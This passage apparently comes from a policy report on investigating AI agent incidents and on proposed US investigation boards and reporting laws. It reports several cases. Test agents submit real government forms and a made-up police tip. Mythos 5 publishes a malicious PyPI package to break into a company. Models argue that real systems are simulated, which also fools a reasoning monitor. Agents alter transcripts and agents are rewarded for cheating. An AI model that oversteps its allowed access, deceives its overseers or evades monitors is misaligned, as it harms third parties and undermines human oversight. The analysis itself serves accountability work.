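Persistence explains the practice form case well. The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, so the model went to the real site and submitted the form there. Persistence explains the other two form cases less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before the final step, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model wrote the police tip during a test on randomly chosen web pages, inventing a sighting of someone "matching the description" although the page described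 no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

All three incidents ended with a false or unwanted form on a real website, so a database that sorted incidents by outcome would group them together. They probably need different fixes. A clear ban on submitting forms might have prevented the police tip, but in the confirmation-page case, Haiku 4.5 already had an instruction to stop and misjudged where the final step was.

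### Sorting the causes of the visa applications

A framework for making such distinctions already existed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods that investigators in aviation and other industries use to analyze human error. They sort causes into three kinds:

- *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent: its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
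- *Contextual factors* come from the particular situation: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and whether they worked, and what information reached it.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes behavior and does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

The causes form a chain. Training may leave an agent inclined to work around obstacles, a broken tool becomes an obstacle, and the agent then makes a bad decision. The framework is useful because it matches each kind of cause to the records that could confirm it. User prompts and details of the tools mainly help with contextual factors, while system documentation and change logs mainly help with system factors. The agent's actions and written reasoning can help with all three kinds of cause.

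The table applies this to the visa applications, assuming they were the government form in Anthropic's account. That is likely, because Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model sent the real form several times in the same evaluation. But Anthropic has not named the agency, and Haiku 4.5's repeated submissions could instead be the visa case.

| Question | Kind of cause | Records needed | Public answer |
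|---|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Contextual | Prompts | To fill in a practice government form; exact wording not published |
| Did the instructions rule out the real site? | Contextual | Prompts | None |
| Why did the agent leave the practice form? | Contextual | Tool errors, state of the browser | The form failed to load, or the agent closed it |
| Why could it reach the real site? | System or contextual | Scaffolding logs, tool permissions | Partial: some tests had live internet access on purpose |
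| Did it recognize the site as real? | Cognitive | Pages it saw, written reasoning | None |
| Why did it submit the form and not stop? | Cognitive and system | Written reasoning, repeat runs, training records | Partial: a general habit of persistence |
| What had changed since earlier models? | System | Model version, change logs | Only that it was an unreleased research model |

The public can therefore work out what happened but not why. If the agent mistook the real site for another practice copy, the test's designers could have made the difference clearer. If its reasoning identified the site as real and it submitted the form anyway, the fault is much more fundamental, and better labels would not fix it. Anthropic presumably has the transcripts that would help show which explanation is right.

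None of the framework's three categories covers the people supervising the agent, although the aviation method that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for supervision and for the organization. An NTSB investigator would ask who approved a test that could reach the real form, and why nobody noticed 19 visa applications going out.

### Running the agent again

An AI developer can come close to rerunning an accident with one condition changed, which crash investigators cannot do with an airplane. It can load the same model, give it the same transcript up to a chosen moment, make the change and see what the model does next. In the visa case, Anthropic could repair the practice form in one set of runs, add the instruction "do not submit anything on a live site" in another, and count the submissions in each. It would need the exact model version and settings, and a record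 of everything the tools returned.

An AI agent's error is hard to trace because the same model given the same task does not always do the same thing. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, an investigator who repeated the test ten times would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing nothing wrong.

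Comparing two conditions takes many more runs. If an extra instruction cut the rate of misbehavior from 20% to 10%, an investigator would need about 200 runs with the instruction and 200 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical calculation. Anthropic's four break-in incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so repeating them from the beginning would be very slow. Restarting from just before the crucial decision is much faster, but the investigator can't learn from it how the agent got into that position.

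Anthropic runs some evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behavior, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. This makes it more important to know how many runs produced the 19 submissions in the visa case, a figure that is missing. Nineteen in 20 runs would point to a badly designed test or a strong tendency in the model, while 19 in 10,000 would be an occasional lapse that a developer could easily miss before release.

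### When the written reasoning misleads

The best public example of such experiments concerns the break-ins. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In their written reasoning, the models repeatedly described what they were seeing as a simulation. Anthropic took this to mean that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise.

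In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, mainly because of what Mythos 5 had done. To get into its target, the model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address, and to register one it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as simulated.

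Anthropic restarted this run and two of the others from various points, in some cases after editing the evidence in front of the model.

| Model | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Made it clearer that the internet was real | It acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much |
| Mythos 5 | Gave unambiguous proof that the internet was real | It stopped |
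| Mythos 5 | Showed separate copies each tool's output without the earlier transcript | They were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system |
| Internal research model | Reran parts of an incident in which it had stopped by itself | It continued the attack in most reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorized the attack | It attacked much less often |

Stronger evidence that the internet was real mostly did not make Mythos 5 attack less, as it should have if the model had attacked only because it thought it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this "biased reasoning". Anthropic had viewed the research model's decision to stop as encouraging, but now thinks it may have been luck.

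Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Its reasoning correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but the experiments give much less reason to expect it would have stopped Mythos 5.

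These results are better evidence than the models' reasoning alone, but they come from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of what happened, but only someone with the same access to the model can repeat the experiments.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's misleading reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did better.

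Repeat tests can also mislead because investigators cannot responsibly send more false applications to the State Department and have to build an imitation. In Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The 30% could mean that they would do the same on the real internet, or only that they recognize a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly reports that models which often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking them.

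### Looking for the cause in training

Repeat runs can show what triggers a behavior but not why the model has the tendency, which may come from training months earlier. OpenAI partly answered this question after the Hugging Face attack, when it found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating.

Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and found no single root cause. It did find examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. These examples did not become more common as that training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding the biased reasoning. It might still have come from an earlier stage.

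Anthropic also found that adding more training tasks designed to teach good behavior reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from training. This is useful evidence about a remedy but weaker evidence about the cause, because training can reduce a behavior without reversing what caused it.

METR has proposed letting outside investigators look into such questions themselves. They would be able to read transcripts, run the models, search the training data, and have a model retrained without parts of that data. A search could show whether the visa model's training had included practice forms that broke, and whether the model had been rewarded for finding another way to submit them. To test whether those tasks had led the model to submit the real form, the developer would train two models in the same way, leave the tasks out of one, and compare how often each submitted it.

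This would be the strongest evidence available about a cause in training, and the most expensive. Repeating the whole training of a leading model for one incident is hardly realistic, so investigators would have to retrain a smaller model or repeat only the last stages, and either might fail to reproduce the effect. A cause can also consist of several changes acting together. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI said, in an explanation Ezell and colleagues cite, that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Removing one change at a time might therefore have wrongly suggested that none of them contributed.

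METR's agreement with Anthropic over the four break-ins is more generous than its terms at OpenAI. It lasts eight weeks at first and covers transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators.

### Keeping the evidence and deciding when to restart

All of these methods depend on someone keeping records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. They recommend that developers keep full logs for an initial period, extend it if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer where agents do riskier work, such as making purchases. Anthropic could still find the January break-in in August because it had kept its own test transcripts. If a customer's agent had filed the visa applications and nobody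 had noticed within a month, the transcript might have been lost, as the cockpit recording from the Alaska flight was.

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued practices that deal with these problems. The practices define a "control incident" and a near miss, and they cover preserving evidence, tamper-resistant logs, root cause analysis and the conditions for restarting work. Including near misses is sensible, because a system that counted only harm would have recorded almost nothing about the visa applications or the police tip.

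Tamper-resistant logs are useful because agents can alter transcripts, as they did with small parts of some transcripts in the Hugging Face attack. Network logs are also useful because they record what left the test, even if it doesn't appear in the agent's reasoning. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs during the earlier break-ins, and who was responsible for reviewing them. It also asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside testing company, had seen unusual traffic before July 23. The letter repeated a question from August 10 that Anthropic had not addressed in its first reply.

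After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably detect such behavior. It moved some tests offline, tightened the limits on its web tools and continued to review its training tasks for any that reward working around restrictions. The cutoff is a strong measure because an agent with no connection cannot submit a visa application, whatever it learned in training. But it is temporary, and it doesn't protect anyone from agents that customers connect to the internet.

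The new safeguards blocked all the October cases when Anthropic tested them, but this was a weak test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. A better test would use incidents that the safeguards' designers had not seen, preferably chosen by someone outside the company. Anthropic currently decides when its own condition has been met, whereas the owner of Davis-Besse needed the NRC's agreement to restart its reactor.

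## Investigation boards for cyber and AI incidents

For three years the United States had an independent board for cyberattacks, but it has none for AI incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which the Biden administration modeled on the NTSB, began work in February 2022. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation. In autumn 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would create a successor and extend its work to AI.

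### A board of part-time experts

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers had entered federal networks through software made by SolarWinds. Senator Mark Warner had already been calling for such panels, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*.

The secretary of homeland security appointed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. They came from the Defense and Justice departments, the National Security Agency, the FBI and private companies, according to Federal News Network's *Establishing a cyber safety review board*. The board started with 15 members and could have up to 20, as PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board* reported. Rob Silvers, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google,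 was his deputy.

The board's members all kept their regular jobs. Wheeler (2024), who had worked in cybersecurity and aviation, told a Senate committee that the board needed "more than 5 staffers", including technical staff who could work alongside an organization that had been attacked. The board had no subpoena power, so it had to rely on what companies chose to tell it.

Biden ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, but DHS gave it a different subject, and it never reviewed SolarWinds. The board published three reports.

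| Published | Subject | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | A flaw in Log4j, free software that countless other programs use to keep logs | Vulnerable copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer |
| August 2023 | Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers | Simple tricks, such as hijacking phone numbers, had beaten well-funded companies; they should stop relying on codes sent by text message |
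| April 2024 | The theft of email from Microsoft's cloud service | Microsoft could have prevented it |

### What the Microsoft report found and changed

The third report is the best test of the board because in it the board judged a single company, while the first two dealt with weaknesses that thousands of companies shared.

When someone signs in to Microsoft's cloud, they receive a digital token that proves who they are, and Microsoft signs each token with a secret key. Hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and used it to forge tokens. Because of a separate flaw, the forged tokens also worked on business and government accounts. In May and June 2023, the hackers read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations.

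Microsoft should have retired the key long before. It used to replace these keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after the process contributed to an outage, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. The board concluded that the company's security culture needed an overhaul.

The board also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company had written that the hackers probably found the key in a file left over from a software crash. It later realized that it had no evidence of this, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Repeated questions from an outside board can evidently get results without a subpoena, but Microsoft had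 good reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal to the federal government. A company with no such contracts might have stopped answering.

A month after the report, Microsoft's chief executive told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security. Its president accepted responsibility for every issue in the report in testimony to a House committee that June. It's hard to say how much of this the board caused, because Microsoft had agreed to give customers more logs for free before the review began and had announced a security program in November 2023. The report probably made the program more ambitious, since it's awkward for a company to promise Congress less than a government board has just recommended.

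### Conflicts of interest

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Safety Review Board*, if the NTSB worked like the CSRB, its investigations would be run by the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and executives from BlackRock and Delta. The main difference between the two bodies is that the NTSB keeps interested companies out of its analysis, while the CSRB let people with jobs in the industry write the conclusions. The comparison is a little unfair, because Adkins recused herself from the review of Microsoft, a competitor of her employer.

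The government also had a conflict of interest, because DHS shares responsibility for protecting civilian federal networks and a DHS official chaired the board that examined attacks on them.

These conflicts would have been hard to remove. The Washington Times (2024), reporting on a Senate hearing that January, noted that security experts move between government and industry and that agencies rely on the leading security firms. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) suggested combining full-time members with part-time ones, who would bring current knowledge, and adding a public process for handling conflicts. It also suggested keeping the board inside DHS in the near term and having Congress consider when to make it independent.

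DHS wanted Congress to establish the board in statute. Its draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have done so while keeping the board in the department. DHS also asked for dedicated funding and subpoena power, which Silvers expected the board to use only rarely, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*.

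The witnesses at the January 2024 hearing disagreed about whether the board should have subpoena power. John Miller, who represented a technology trade association, opposed it. Trey Herr, a cybersecurity researcher at the Atlantic Council, thought the board would need it when a company had profits to protect. In his written testimony, Herr (2024) also told senators not to treat the CSRB as the final version, because aviation got its first investigating body in the 1920s and its present one only in the 1970s.

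Congress passed none of these changes. In July 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to write the board into law "so that no future presidential administration could abolish it", according to The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown*. That bill failed too. On January 20, 2025, the first day of the new administration, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who had broken into American phone companies, and never finished. Senators later urged the homeland security secretary to bring the board back and warned that its uncertain future was weakening cyber defenses in government and industry, ExecutiveGov reported.

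Presidents have fired individual NTSB members, but only Congress can abolish the NTSB. An executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), and a memo stopped its work without an act of Congress.

### Two bills for a new board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. For Markey's bill, the table draws on Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, and ExecutiveGov. For the House bill, it draws on Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

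| | NTSB | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Separate agency | Independent body that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS |
| Members | Five, with Senate confirmation and five-year terms; at most three from one party | The same | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Triggers | The law requires some investigations; the NTSB chooses others | Major incidents in federal civilian systems and in other systems, particularly critical infrastructure | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, if a majority of the board votes to investigate |
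| Subpoenas | Yes | Yes | Rules on access to information; the press accounts mention no subpoenas |
| Liability | Its reports are inadmissible in suits for damages | The board assigns no fault or liability | The board assigns no civil or criminal liability |
| Publication | Report and docket | Public findings and recommendations | Recommendations, and criteria for choosing cases |
| Near misses | Investigates some; NASA collects confidential reports | Investigates them, and runs a voluntary, anonymized reporting system | The press accounts mention none |

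Markey's bill is much closer to the NTSB model. It would also have the board examine failures by regulators, as the NTSB did when it criticized the FAA over the Potomac collision. The House bill would put the board inside CISA, which issues binding security orders to federal agencies. If hackers got into a federal network because one of those orders was too weak, the board would have to fault its own parent agency.

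Neither bill clearly covers the events that prompted them. Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure. Under Markey's bill, the board could perhaps investigate the attack as a weakness in the AI supply chain, which Johnson lists among the board's subjects. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, a majority would have to agree that the attack was major enough. The State Department's visa website is a federal system, but a model that submits unwanted forms on it hasn't broken into anything. Both bills start from cyberattacks and add AI, so they probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that caused harm without hacking, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice.

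A clause saying that a board "assigns no liability" does not by itself stop a plaintiff's lawyer from reading the board's report to a jury. The NTSB's protection is stronger because it covers the report itself. ExecutiveGov describes the House bill more broadly, saying that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. If the bill goes that far, companies would have much less reason to fight over a report's wording.

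Neither bill seems to have moved since its introduction, and both will expire when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, the date that Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, give for the change of control. Luttrell announced in 2025 that he would not run again. Markey's prospects look better because Democrats won both chambers in November. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A new board would not take over any committee's work, but those committees would still have to agree on which of them handles the bill.

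### Other ways to investigate

In November a cross-party group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response body after an AI failure. Its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence services to assess the causes and inform Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus could produce a useful briefing within days, but not an investigation, because it has no technical staff or legal powers and would depend on whatever the company told it.

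AI companies already exchange some information in private. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help developers warn each other quickly. But outsiders can't see what the companies share or whether anyone acts on it, much as they can't see INPO's evaluations of nuclear plants.

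In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a more public system. It would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, with an independent agency to investigate. It makes sense for reporting to come before investigation, because a board can't choose its cases well if it hears only about those that reach the newspapers.

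### What the reporting laws supply

Several laws already require companies to report AI incidents, and Congress is considering more. The table lists the main ones. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes the first of the two federal bills, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the second.

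| Law or bill | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with it; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
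| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
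| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates, to that department | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown; theft of a model; dangerous capabilities | 7 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Companies that spend over $100 million on training a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it, to DHS | Covered incidents outside structured testing | 15 days |

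California sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception category could have required OpenAI to report it. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive it, so the exception might not apply. But a lawyer could argue either side, and in doubtful cases a company is likely to prefer the reading that doesn't require it to report.

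The Kill Switch Act has a bigger gap, because it would not have covered the attack that OpenAI disclosed two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes structured testing and systems that a company hasn't offered to customers, and the attack began in a test with an unreleased model. Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, fits the case much better because it explicitly covers attempts to evade human oversight and sets no threshold of harm for them.

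Article 73 would not have applied either, since an internal test isn't a high-risk system on the European market. The European Commission has proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models come under a different article. Those that sign the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

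All these deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, so a shorter deadline helps little if nobody is looking for incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal that an Australian government agency used. According to Johnson, OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. A 72-hour rule would have brought that notice forward by some weeks, but it would not have shortened the two months OpenAI took to discover the break-in.

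Even a prompt report is only a starting point for an investigation. California requires the report to include the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't require transcripts, logs or training records, and the office that receives the report has no staff to reconstruct an agent's run. The public will see only anonymized annual summaries. The California law also doesn't require companies to preserve evidence, though recent US federal guidance covers doing so.

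Article 73 protects evidence better. The provider must investigate the incident, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is similar to the NTSB's rule against touching wreckage, and American lawmakers could adopt it by adding one sentence to a law.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override California's and New York's incident-reporting rules and a similar law in Illinois. It would create a confidential federal reporting channel open to developers and the public, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to it.

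### Would an AI board work?

Brookhaven's researchers opposed a separate nuclear board partly because serious events were rare, an argument that applies less well to AI now than it did a year ago. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing on December 2 discussed hacks that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had carried out in the preceding six months. The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic also share causes, such as tests with a route to the internet and agents that worked around obstacles, so a board could draw general lessons even though AI incidents range from an attack on Hugging Face to a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the board also covered ordinary cyberattacks, it would have plenty to do even in a year with few AI incidents.

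Companies will object that investigators would see their trade secrets. The NTSB already sees trade secrets, such as Boeing's designs, and federal law generally bars it from publishing them. For many AI incidents, the most important evidence would be transcripts and the company's internal messages, and investigators could do without examining the model's architecture. The objection is harder to answer when the cause is in the training, because the training data and reward system are among the things a developer most wants to keep secret. A board could examine them in confidence and publish its conclusions, but, as with England's hospital investigator, outsiders couldn't check those conclusions against the evidence.

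National security raises a similar difficulty. A detailed account of how agents escaped a test might help someone else attack the same weakness, and some models do classified work. The CSRB published a frank report on Chinese espionage without revealing anything that seriously hurt the government, which suggests the problem is manageable for civilian cases. Wheeler wanted the board to stay out of classified matters. That would keep its reports public, but would also let the government take an embarrassing case away from the board by classifying it.

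Another objection is the shortage of experts, since the people who understand these models best work for the companies that build them, usually for far more than a federal salary. This is a serious problem for a board that works alone, but less so for one that can require a company's engineers to explain their systems, as the NTSB does. The board would still need enough specialists of its own to notice a misleading explanation, and RAND found that the NTSB itself risked having too few. Another of the House Republicans' November bills would set up a trial program at CISA to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. Part-time members could also help, if they don't vote on cases involving their employers or their employers' rivals.

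Speed may be the strongest objection to an AI board. An AI company may replace a model several times in the time the NTSB takes to investigate one major accident. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made a related point about regulation, asking how useful a rule would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. But the CSRB finished its Microsoft review in about eight months with a handful of staff, and an AI board could make urgent recommendations before finishing an investigation, as the NTSB does. Many of the causes also remain after the model is replaced. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026, and they could make the same mistake with any later model. A slow board would, however, lose the chance to rerun the agent unless it could order the company to keep a copy of the model and everything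 needed to run it.

Other critics think existing agencies are enough. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors light regulation, told the hearing that Congress should "put our existing laws to work". He wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, to do more. He also argued that these incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people designed the tests, issued the credentials and supervised the runs.

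Chilson is right about the decisions, but that is a reason to investigate them. An enforcement agency looks into whether someone broke a law, and here it may well find that no one did. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and Johnson notes that in many of the reported cases no human had asked the agent to break in anywhere. A prosecutor who finds no intent closes the case, and the public may never learn why staff didn't stop the test. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested changing the hacking law so that developers are criminally liable for their agents' hacks. This would give companies a strong reason to secure their tests, but it would also give every engineer involved a reason not to talk to investigators. If Congress wants both Hawley's change and a board, it will have to decide how far to protect what those engineers tell the board.
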